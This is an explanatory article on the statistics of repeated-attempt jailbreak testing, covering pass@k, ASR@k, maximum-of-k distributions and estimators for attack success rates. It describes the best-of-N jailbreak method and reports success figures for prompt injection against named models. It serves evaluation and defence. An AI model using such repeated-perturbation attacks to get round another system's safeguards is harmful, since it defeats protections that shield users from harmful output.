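# Repeated jailbreak attempts as the maximum of k discrete draws: what pass@k and attack success rates can and cannot show

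## How repeated-attempt attacks are run and scored

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it in full the next time, and an attacker who is refused can ask again. Anyone who measures how well a model resists jailbreaks therefore has to set the number of tries. The attack success rate, the figure researchers most often report, can be below 1% for a single try and above 75% for 10,000 tries, with the same model and the same set of requests.

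### One attempt

Repeated-attempt tests start from a fixed set of harmful requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt on one request as three steps. An attacker, usually a program, turns the request into a prompt. The model under test then generates an answer. Finally, a judge (a keyword filter, another language model or a person) compares the answer with the request and scores it 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

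Chance can enter at every step. The attacker may vary the wording at random. The model draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. A judge that is itself a language model may give different verdicts on the same answer. Feng and colleagues treat these steps as a unit, so each attempt draws a new prompt, answer and verdict. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the chance that a single attempt on a given request ends in a 1. It depends on the request, the attacker, the model and the judge.

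Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the judge matters. They put 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, none of the 50 counted as a success under any of their three judges. With 100 answers per request, a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes, while a language model that scored the answers for specificity and convincingness counted 25. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent.

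The definition of one attempt is also partly a choice. Some attackers work through a conversation of several turns. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) counts the whole conversation as one attempt, but notes that each turn could be counted instead. An attacker with ten attempts gets many more turns if each conversation counts as one.

### The best-of-n attack

The simplest repeated-attempt attack resends a request with small random changes until one version works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) named this attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Before each attempt, the program applies a new perturbation, a random change to the wording or form of the request that leaves its meaning readable. It sends the changed request, passes the answer to the judge, and stops at the first success or when the budget runs out. The procedure requires no access to the model's internals and does not use the result of one attempt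 to improve the next.

Hughes and colleagues ran the attack on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked each once in plain wording. The share rose to 41% with 100 perturbed attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. The team also checked by hand every answer that the automatic judge had flagged. This check matters more here than in a one-shot test, because a search that runs until the judge returns a 1 will also stop when the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer.

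Stopping at the first success saves the attacker effort but doesn't change whether the attack succeeds. The attacker continues until an attempt works or all k are used, so the attack succeeds whenever at least one of the k attempts would have worked. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the sequential attack as k parallel attempts.

### From pass@k to ASR@k

The usual score for a repeated-attempt attack, pass@k, comes from code generation, where programmers can ask a language model for several versions of a program and keep one that works. Kulal and colleagues scored models this way in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k when introducing Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of k generated programs passes all the problem's unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's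 output. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Safety researchers use the same arithmetic as pass@k but count successful attacks instead of correct answers. *The Show-Up Attack*, a 2026 study of AI subagents that sway the agent supervising them, explicitly adapts the method of Chen and colleagues in this way. The resulting quantity, ASR@k (attack success rate in k attempts), is the expected share of requests with at least one success when the attacker makes k attempts on each. Its complement, survival, is the expected share of requests on which all k attempts fail. "ASR" without a suffix usually means ASR@1, but Nguyen and colleagues use it when counting a request as a success if any of several answers succeeded.

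Pass@k was borrowed from the evaluation of programs, and it fits jailbreaks less well. Unit tests return a clear pass or fail, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that pass@k needs such a yes-or-no notion of correctness and does not suit open-ended writing. An answer to a harmful request is open-ended writing that can be vague, partly right or wrong in one decisive detail, yet the judge has to score it as 0 or 1.

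ASR@k also inherits from pass@k the assumption that someone can identify the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues interpret pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance. In their tests, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program among 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. Without the oracle, selecting the program to which the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5%, and selecting one at random solved 37.7%. An attacker can easily tell a refusal from an answer, but telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one may require knowledge the attacker lacks. To that extent, ASR@k overstates what the attacker gains.

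Miscounting attempts causes larger errors. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some implementations for coding agents applied the pass@k formula to the unit tests of a single program, as if each test were a separate attempt. In its two constructed examples, one program passes 4 of its 10 tests and the other passes 2 of its 5. Neither solves its task, because that requires passing every test, but the misapplied formula gives them pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.000.

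### Why the result is a maximum

If a failed attempt counts as 0 and a success as 1, the maximum of k attempts is 1 when at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. ASR@k is the expected value of this maximum, averaged over the requests. If the judge instead grades severity, for example from 0 to 4, the maximum is the grade of the most severe answer the attacker obtained, and one general formula covers both cases.

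Take one request with p = 1%, and suppose that no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99, and k attempts all fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself k times. So the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.99^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. It passes one half at the 69th attempt. A hundred attempts don't guarantee a success, even though they produce one on average. Of many attackers with a hundred attempts each, about 37% would get no successes, 37% exactly one and 26% two or more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a jailbreak study that used 392 answers per request. With that many attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

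The average outcome of an attempt stays at 1% throughout. More attempts give a more precise estimate of the average but don't change it, whereas the maximum can only rise. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a third summary, the minimum, by counting a request as broken only if *all* k attempts succeed. This score falls as k grows, and a prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row. The minimum is a sensible measure of how reliable a jailbreak is, but the wrong one for an attacker who needs a single answer.

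Safety reports often give the average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a headline harmless response rate of 94.67% for plainly harmful requests, which is the share of prompts to which the model without a system prompt gave no harmful help. This rate applies to someone who asks once, and it is not enough to work out how likely someone who asks a hundred times is to get harmful help.

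The same document reports both the average and the maximum for tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a file. Prompt injections differ from chat jailbreaks but are scored the same way. An automated attacker, optimised on the test scenarios, made 200 attempts on each one. The rows below are for models with reasoning mode on and without Anthropic's added injection detectors.

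| Test by Anthropic | Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

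In the first row, fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded, but two thirds of the scenarios were broken at least once. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have very different average success rates but nearly the same share of scenarios broken, because 200 attempts are enough to break almost every scenario. In the computer-use rows, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Opus 5 let through five attempts out of 2,800, all in one scenario, and Fable 5.1 let through two, in two scenarios. With so few successes the reversal may well be noise, but such a reversal is mathematically possible. Not every developer publishes both measures. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives a single robustness score for attacks of this type.

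### Independence, with coins

In the first row of the table, 13 of the 40 scenarios survived all 200 attempts. If every scenario had the same 2.68% chance of falling on each attempt, and no attempt affected another, each scenario would have about a 0.4% chance of surviving 200 attempts, and we would expect no more than one to survive. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in some of the scenarios.

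Draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same distribution and the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Repeated tosses of one coin are the standard example. Suppose instead that a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, and someone picks a coin without looking and tosses it repeatedly. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the coin is more likely to be the 90% one, so the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 82%. The tosses are therefore independent only to someone who knows which coin was picked, which is called conditional independence.

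The difference shows up in the maximum. Five tosses of a fair coin give at least one head 97% of the time. Five tosses of a coin drawn from the bag give at least one head only 70% of the time, because anyone who draws the 10% coin will often get only tails.

Some requests are more likely to succeed on each attempt than others. Chen and colleagues report Codex's success rates on three of their programming problems as 90%, 17% and 0.5%. The average is about 36%, and ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once almost 99% of the time. Calculating the ten-attempt success rate for each problem and then averaging gives 63%, because ten attempts still rarely solve the third problem. For this reason Feng and colleagues, and *The Great Pretender* after them, give each request its own success probability p and assume only conditional independence, meaning that attempts on one request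 are i.i.d. once its p is fixed.

This assumption is weaker than assuming the same p for every scenario, but it could still be false. Differences in difficulty could explain why thirteen scenarios survived, but so could a tendency for attempts to fail together. Outside the laboratory, earlier attempts may also change the conditions for later ones; Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

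How far a figure for k attempts can be trusted depends on three questions. The first is what follows from the formula, for grades as well as for yes-or-no verdicts. The second is whether a tester who has recorded a thousand attempts per request can work out the success rate at ten thousand, as Hughes and colleagues tried to do by fitting a power law. The third is whether attempts on a real model are independent and have the same probability of success each time.

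## The maximum of k draws from a discrete distribution

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. When the judge grades severity, the distribution of the highest of k grades also follows from the probability of each grade on a single attempt. The derivation assumes i.i.d. attempts at one request, with a fixed attacker, model and judge.

### From one attempt to the highest of k

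Write F(x) for the probability that a single attempt scores x or lower. The highest of k grades is at most x exactly when all k grades are at most x. Because the attempts are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(max ≤ x) = F(x)^k.

This includes the cases in which every grade is below x. Write F(x−) for the probability that a single attempt scores strictly below x. Subtracting those cases leaves the probability that the highest grade is exactly x:

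P(max = x) = F(x)^k − F(x−)^k.

With a yes-or-no verdict, an attempt scores below 1 with probability 1 − p and never scores above 1, so F(1−) = 1 − p and F(1) = 1. The maximum of k draws is therefore 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the formula for ASR@k on a single request.

Developers also use best-of-n selection to improve answers. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the same law for this procedure and mentions jailbreaking as another use of it. The proof assumes that no two answers have the same reward. A judge with three grades violates this assumption, since thousands of different refusals all score 0. The formula still gives the chance that the best answer has grade x, but not the chance that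 it is one particular answer with that grade.

The mean of the maximum takes one more step. A grade of 2 passes two thresholds, "at least 1" and "at least 2", and a grade of 1 passes only the lower one. A whole-number grade therefore equals the number of thresholds it passes, and its mean is the sum of the probabilities of passing each one. The maximum exceeds x with probability 1 − F(x)^k, so

E[max] = Σ (1 − F(x)^k), summed over x = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

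Each term is the success rate in k attempts under a stricter definition of success. A judge that grades from 0 to 4 is therefore equivalent to four yes-or-no judges, each with its own p.

### A severity scale with three grades

Suppose a judge grades each attempt 0 for a refusal, 1 for partial help and 2 for a full harmful answer, with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The mean grade of a single attempt is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.06. To calculate the distribution of the highest grade, we use the single-attempt values F(0) = 0.95, F(1) = 0.99 and F(2) = 1, which give the following results.

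| Attempts | Highest grade is 0 | Highest grade is 1 | Highest grade is 2 | Mean highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 30.6% | 9.6% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.0% | 63.4% | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 0.004% | 99.996% | 2.00 |

In the row for ten attempts, the chance of at least one answer graded 1 or higher is 0.401, and the chance of at least one graded 2 is 0.096. Their sum, rounded, is the mean of 0.50.

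The chance that partial help is the best the attacker gets rises to 54% at 40 attempts and then falls, because full answers become more likely. Beyond 40 attempts, a tester who tracked only the share of requests with partial help as their best result would see that share shrink as the attack grew more successful.

The average grade of 0.06 doesn't determine any of this. A model that gave partial help on 6% of attempts and refused the rest would have the same average, but it would never give full help, however many attempts were made. A model that gave full help on 3% of attempts and refused the rest would also average 0.06, and a hundred attempts would have a 95% chance of getting full help at least once.

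A weakness of the mean highest grade is that it depends on how the judge numbers the grades. If a full answer counted as 10 instead of 2, the mean at ten attempts would rise from 0.50 to 1.26 with no change in the model or the attack. The probabilities in the table are safer to report because they would stay the same, as the maximum depends only on the order of the grades.

### The wait for the first success

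An attacker who stops at the first success may want to know how many attempts that will take. With a yes-or-no verdict, the first success comes at attempt t if t − 1 attempts fail and the next one succeeds:

P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) × p.

The waiting time T has a geometric distribution. Some texts count only the failures before the first success, which makes every value smaller by one. T is greater than k exactly when the first k attempts all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. T therefore contains the same information as the maximum, because the attack succeeds within k attempts if and only if T is at most k.

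The number of attempts needed for a chance of success of at least q is ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. This comes from solving 1 − (1 − p)^k = q for k.

| Per-attempt success rate | Mean wait | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 6,932 | 23,025 |

For small p, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success and about 2.3/p for a 90% chance, so a defence that cuts p to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. The mean number of attempts to the first success, 1/p, is higher than 0.69/p because a few attackers need very many attempts. At p = 1%, about one attacker in twenty still has no success after 300 attempts.

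An attacker who stops at the first success or after k attempts, whichever comes first, makes [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p attempts on average. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is about 63 attempts.

The number of attempts until the first success follows a geometric distribution, which is memoryless. If p is known to be 1%, an attacker who has already failed a hundred times still needs another hundred attempts on average, the same as one who is just starting. In practice nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from recorded attempts, and a hundred failures are evidence that it is low.

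### When several attempts tie

On a scale with few grades, several attempts often share the highest one. Daly (2026), in *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*, gives the exact law for the number of draws that tie. Exactly m of k attempts share the maximum with probability

C(k, m) × Σ P(X = x)^m × F(x−)^(k−m), summed over the grades x,

where X is the grade of a single attempt and C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m attempts out of k. The chosen attempts all score x and the others all score less. In the three-grade example with 100 attempts, a single attempt holds the highest grade alone only 39% of the time.

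Textbook formulas for continuous scores fail here because discrete draws can tie. When a score can take any value in a range, two draws practically never coincide. The maximum then has density k × f(x) × F(x)^(k−1), where f is the density of a single draw, because one of the k draws lands at x and the other k − 1 land below it. For best-of-n selection, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the difference of two powers for a discrete set of answers and the factor k × F(x)^(k−1) for densities.

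The density formula gives wrong results if the discrete probability P(X = x) is used in place of the density. For grade 2 and 100 attempts it gives 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, where the correct probability is 63.4%. For 200 attempts it gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. The results are too high because the formula counts an attack once for every attempt that reached the highest grade. Summed over all three grades at 100 attempts, it gives 3.07, the average number of attempts that tie for the maximum.

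Many alignment papers made a related mistake when measuring how far choosing the best of k answers (best-of-n selection) shifts a model's output distribution. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, as ln k − (k − 1)/k. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred. Selection can at most make the preferred output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at k = 100 and grows without limit. The formula is accurate only when each possible answer is so improbable that k draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. A yes-or-no verdict does not meet this condition, because it has only two possible values and any three draws must include a repeat.

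Breaking ties at random restores the link to the continuous case. *Running minimum in the best-choice problem* (Gnedin, Kozieł and Sulkowska, 2021) replaces each discrete draw with a random number between 0 and 1. In the three-grade example, a refusal becomes a random number between 0 and 0.95, partial help becomes one between 0.95 and 0.99, and a full answer becomes one between 0.99 and 1. Each interval's width equals the probability of its grade, so the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and practically never tie. The attempt with the largest number also has the highest grade. The probability that all k numbers are below 0.99 is 0.99^k, which is again the chance that no attempt gets a full answer.

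Results about rank still hold for discrete grades if ties are broken at random, but results about improvement do not. With ties broken this way, each of 101 attempts is equally likely to rank first, so the last one does so with probability 1/101, or about 1%. The probability that it raises the highest grade is only 0.39%. In the other cases where it ranks first, it has only tied the previous highest grade, and the attacker gains nothing.

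### What happens as the number of draws grows

As k grows, the maximum on a bounded scale settles on the highest grade that has positive probability. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) explains that if a single draw can hit the top of the scale with positive probability, then even after shifting or rescaling, the maximum can have only degenerate limits, in which all the probability sits on one value. A very long attack therefore shows which grades the model can produce. How soon it reaches the top grade depends on that grade's probability in a single attempt.

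Some discrete quantities have no upper bound, such as the number of attempts per request needed to break every request in a test set. This number is the largest of the individual waiting times. If each of 159 requests (the size of Hughes and colleagues' test set) had a success probability of p = 1% per attempt, an attacker would need 542 attempts per request for an even chance of breaking them all.

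Extreme-value theory describes the maximum of a large number of draws. Its central theorem concerns the maximum after subtracting one constant and dividing by another, both chosen to suit the number of draws. If this rescaled maximum converges to a non-degenerate distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to the Fréchet, Weibull or Gumbel family. Exponential waiting times, the continuous counterpart of geometric ones, are a simple case. Pitman and Yakubovich (2017), in *Extremes and gaps in sampling from a GEM random discrete distribution*, recall that the maximum of k standard exponential draws, minus ln k, converges to the Gumbel distribution as k grows.

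Discrete draws must first satisfy a condition on the tail. As x rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the hazard must shrink to zero:

P(X = x) / P(X ≥ x) → 0.

The hazard at x is the chance that a draw that has reached x goes no higher. For whole numbers, the condition means that each step removes a smaller and smaller share of the remaining tail. Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) note in *Discrete Extremes* that many common discrete distributions fail this condition, including the geometric, Poisson and negative binomial.

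A geometric wait is exactly t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1) × p and at least t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1). The hazard is the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is p at every t, so it does not shrink as t grows.

For example, when p = 1/2, the expected number of waiting times above 10 among 1,024 is exactly 1, and the maximum has a 37% chance of being at most 10. Among 1,448 waiting times, the expected number is 1.41 above 10 and 0.71 above 11, and the maximum has a 24% chance of being at most 10 and a 49% chance of being at most 11. No whole-number limit gives 37% again until there are 2,048 waiting times, when the limit is 11. The probabilities repeat this cycle with every doubling, so they do not converge.

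A geometric wait is an exponential wait rounded up to a whole number, which explains the cycle. As the number of draws grows, the maximum of the exponential waits moves slowly up past the whole numbers while its spread stays the same, so the effect of rounding keeps changing. Barbe (2008), in *An elementary approach to extreme values theory*, proves that no increasing transformation of the geometric maximum, linear or not, removes the problem.

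How the maximum behaves as the number of draws grows depends on how fast the distribution's tail falls. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (Ottolini, 2020) shows that the maximum of many Poisson counts, whose tail falls faster than a geometric one, almost always takes one of two neighbouring values, and that the probability of each keeps changing as more draws are added. With a slower tail, a discrete maximum can have a proper limiting distribution. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* gives the example of rounding a Pareto variable, whose tail falls as a power of x, to whole numbers. Its maximum spreads out as the number of draws grows, so the effect of rounding becomes negligible.

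These failures matter less in practice than one might expect from the theorems. At p = 1%, the waiting times spread over hundreds of attempts, and rounding to a whole attempt changes the probabilities for their maximum by less than half a percentage point. *Rates of convergence for extremes of geometric random variables* (2015) reports that the geometric maximum has a limit law if p shrinks towards zero as the number of draws grows. For a fixed p, it recommends approximating the maximum with a Gumbel distribution rounded to whole numbers. Hitz and colleagues fit discrete versions of the usual tail models to count data, and in their simulations these did better than the continuous model when the data contained many ties.

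### With yes-or-no verdicts, everything depends on p

Extreme-value theory is unnecessary for a single request with a yes-or-no verdict. It approximates a maximum whose exact distribution is unknown or awkward, but here the exact distribution can be written down for every k, with p as the only unknown. There is also no tail shape to study, because every success has the highest possible value, 1.

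That changes if p varies between requests, as the clustering of successes in Anthropic's tests suggests. A maximum can then have limits that are impossible for i.i.d. draws. Pitman and Yakubovich give an example in which every draw in a sequence includes the same random amount. If the rest of each draw is bounded, the maximum converges to the shared amount plus a constant, so its limit can have any distribution. In a jailbreak test, all attempts on a request share its p. As k grows, at least one attempt eventually succeeds on every request with a positive p, so ASR@k approaches the share of requests whose p is above zero, which may be well below 100%.

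Letting a discrete distribution vary can also remove irregularities that occur when it is fixed. With a geometric distribution with fixed p, the number of ties cycles indefinitely, but Pitman and Yakubovich report that these cycles disappear in a large class of models with a random hazard. The maximum of Poisson counts has no limit law when the rate is fixed. According to *Asymptotic tail properties of Poisson mixture distributions* (2023), it may have one when the rate varies, depending on how the rate is distributed.

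For attacks, the distribution of p across requests matters most, especially its lower end. Survival at k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over the requests, and when k is large, only requests with p close to zero contribute to it. Because p is continuous, extreme-value forecasts of attacks work with success probabilities or similar scores rather than with verdicts. A request with p = 0.1% has a less than one in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts, compared with 37% for p = 0.01% and 90% for p = 0.001%. A tester who made only 100 attempts on each of the three would most likely see no successes.

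## Estimating success in k attempts from recorded attempts

A tester cannot observe p directly, but can record n attempts on a request and count the c that succeeded. If the attacker's budget k is no larger than n, that record is enough to estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The simplest method, which Kulal and colleagues used to test generated programs, is to make exactly k attempts and note whether any succeeded. This gives only a 0 or a 1 for each request, so the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

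### Counting subsets

Imagine picking k of the n recorded attempts at random, without picking any attempt twice. There are C(n, k) possible selections. A selection contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, and C(n − c, k) selections are of that kind. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The combinatorial estimate of success in k attempts is the share of all possible selections of k recorded attempts that include at least one success. With five recorded attempts, two successes and k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate is 70%. If fewer than k attempts failed, every selection includes a success and the estimate is 100%.

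The estimate is unbiased, meaning that if the tester could repeat the whole test many times, the estimates would average out to the true value. If attempts are i.i.d., all k attempts in any selection, such as the first k, fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the selection contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The estimate is the average over all selections. The selections overlap and so depend on one another, but this doesn't affect the expected value of their average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) gives this proof. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by summing over the binomial distribution of c, using the identity C(n − c, k) × C(n, c) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c). After factoring out (1 − p)^k, the remaining terms are binomial probabilities for n − k attempts, which add up to 1.

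For a whole test set, the tester calculates the estimate for each request and then averages the estimates. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pooling all attempts into a single success rate first generally gives a different quantity when k is above 1. The binomial coefficients in the estimate can also be impractically large; C(10,000, 5,000) has about 3,000 digits. Chen and colleagues avoid such numbers by cancelling factors and multiplying the remaining ratios one at a time.

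### Why putting c/n into the formula gives too low a result

A more obvious method is to estimate p as c/n and substitute it into the formula for the maximum, which gives the plug-in estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. With one success in 100 attempts, the combinatorial and plug-in estimates are close at k = 10 (10% and 9.6%), but they are 50% and 39.5% at k = 50, and 100% and 63.4% at k = 100.

The plug-in estimate corresponds to picking k recorded attempts with replacement, so the same failure can be picked several times. For every k above 1, it is biased low unless p is exactly 0 or 1. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Survival, (1 − x)^k, is convex in x. The observed share c/n equals p on average, but estimated survival rises more when c/n is too low than it falls when c/n is too high by the same amount.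 Estimated survival is therefore too high on average, and estimated success too low.

The combinatorial estimate is correct on average, though it can look too high in a single test. If p is 1%, the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63.4%. A tester who records one success in 100 attempts gets exactly that figure from the plug-in estimate, but 100% from the combinatorial one. However, about 37% of testers record no successes, and both methods then give 0%. The other testers' estimates must therefore average more than 63.4% for the overall average to be correct. The combinatorial method gives them all 100%, which brings the overall average to 63.4%, while the plug-in estimates average only 47% across all testers.

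The table shows results over many repetitions of a test with 100 attempts at p = 1%. The spread is the standard deviation of the estimate for a single request, in percentage points.

| k | True chance | Combinatorial: average | Spread | Plug-in: average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.1 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 32.4 | 32.7% | 27.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 48.2 | 47.1% | 37.3 |

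Recording more attempts reduces the bias slowly. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remains even when n is more than five times k. In the example, 500 recorded attempts bring the average plug-in estimate for k = 100 to 59.8%, which is almost four percentage points too low. The bias also makes tests hard to compare, because a tester who records more attempts will, on average, report a higher success rate for the same model and attack.

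### Unbiased but noisy

The combinatorial estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. When k = n, the only possible selection is the whole record, so the estimate is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise. When k = 50 and n = 100, there are many possible selections, but they overlap so much that averaging over them helps little. The estimate is 0% with no successes, 50% with one and about 75% with two.

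Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance from this overlap. If two random selections of k attempts share exactly r attempts with probability w(r), the variance is

Σ w(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k − r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r = 1 to k.

Selections that share no attempts add nothing to the variance. When n is much larger than k, Walder and Karkhanis show that the variance is approximately k² × p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n. In the example, this approximation gives the right spread at k = 10, but at k = 100 it gives 37 points instead of 48.

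In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues studied the similar problem of estimating the best score a researcher can expect from k training runs. In their simulations, the unbiased estimate had the highest variance and the plug-in estimate had the lowest mean squared error. When they compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 runs each, the unbiased estimate also led them to pick the worse one more often. They recommend the plug-in estimate, which is slightly biased but less noisy.

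That advice suits a single maximum but works poorly for attack success rates, which average over many requests, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. For one request in the example, at k = 100, the plug-in estimate has a smaller root-mean-square error than the combinatorial estimate, 41 points against 48. For a test set of 159 such requests, the combinatorial average has a typical error of 4 points, while the plug-in average is still 16 points too low.

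The number of attempts to record also depends on the size of the test set. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, recommends n of at least 2k to 4k. It calculates that, even for the worst possible p, this gives a 95% margin of error of at most 2 points on a benchmark of 974 programming problems. With only 40 requests and the same number of attempts per request, the margin could be as large as about 10 points.

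A plotted curve of ASR@k can hide this noise. The combinatorial estimate never falls as k rises, so the curve looks smooth even when it is based on few successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which applies the estimator to jailbreaks as well as mathematics, notes that the points on such a curve come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated. The errors also differ in size from one k to another.

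### Graded outcomes

If the judge grades severity, the tester can estimate the expected highest grade by the same counting argument. Sort the n grades from lowest to highest and call them x(1) to x(n). The attempt at rank i is the highest-ranked member of a selection if the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 ranks below it, which happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) selections. The average highest grade over all selections is therefore

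Σ x(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i = k to n.

The sum starts at k because the highest-scoring of k attempts can't rank lower than kth from the bottom. Walder and Karkhanis prove that this estimate is unbiased for any numerical score. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a study of models that shorten mathematical proofs, also derives the estimate and obtains the expected minimum by reversing the sign of every score.

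For five attempts graded 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, with k = 2, the weights for ranks 2 to 5 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the estimate is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3. The order of tied attempts doesn't affect the estimate. Swapping the two attempts graded 1 swaps their weights, but both weights multiply the same grade.

The thresholds from the previous section give the same answer. Three of the five attempts scored at least 1, so the combinatorial estimate for "at least 1" is 90%. One scored at least 2, so the estimate for "at least 2" is 40%. These add up to 1.3, but the two percentages are still the better figures to report.

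### When no attempt succeeds

With c = 0, both methods give 0% for every k. The usual standard error is also 0, because it too uses c/n in place of p. Milletarì and Kundu warn that neither figure shows that p is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about medical trials in which no patient suffered a complication.

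An upper confidence limit is more useful. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since a higher p would make such a clean record even less likely. For n = 100 the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 2.95%.

If all n recorded attempts failed, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per attempt at about 3/n. The corresponding limit on the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). After 100 failed attempts, this limit is 26% for k = 10 and 95% for k = 100. To bring it down to 5%, a tester needs more than 58k recorded attempts, all of them failures.

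Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what clean results can support at different rates. Ruling out a rate of 1% at this level of confidence takes 299 attempts, which is easily feasible. Rare harms are much harder to rule out. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is 0.77 times as likely if the true rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two. By the formula above, such a result limits the average rate to 0.57%, which still allows up to a 44% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

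Upper limits for single requests shouldn't be averaged across a test set, because the result is too high. If 100 attempts failed on each of 40 requests, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be as high as 95% for any single request considered alone. But if it were that high for all 40, it would be almost impossible for every attempt to have failed. Taken together, the 40 results limit the average chance to about 7%.

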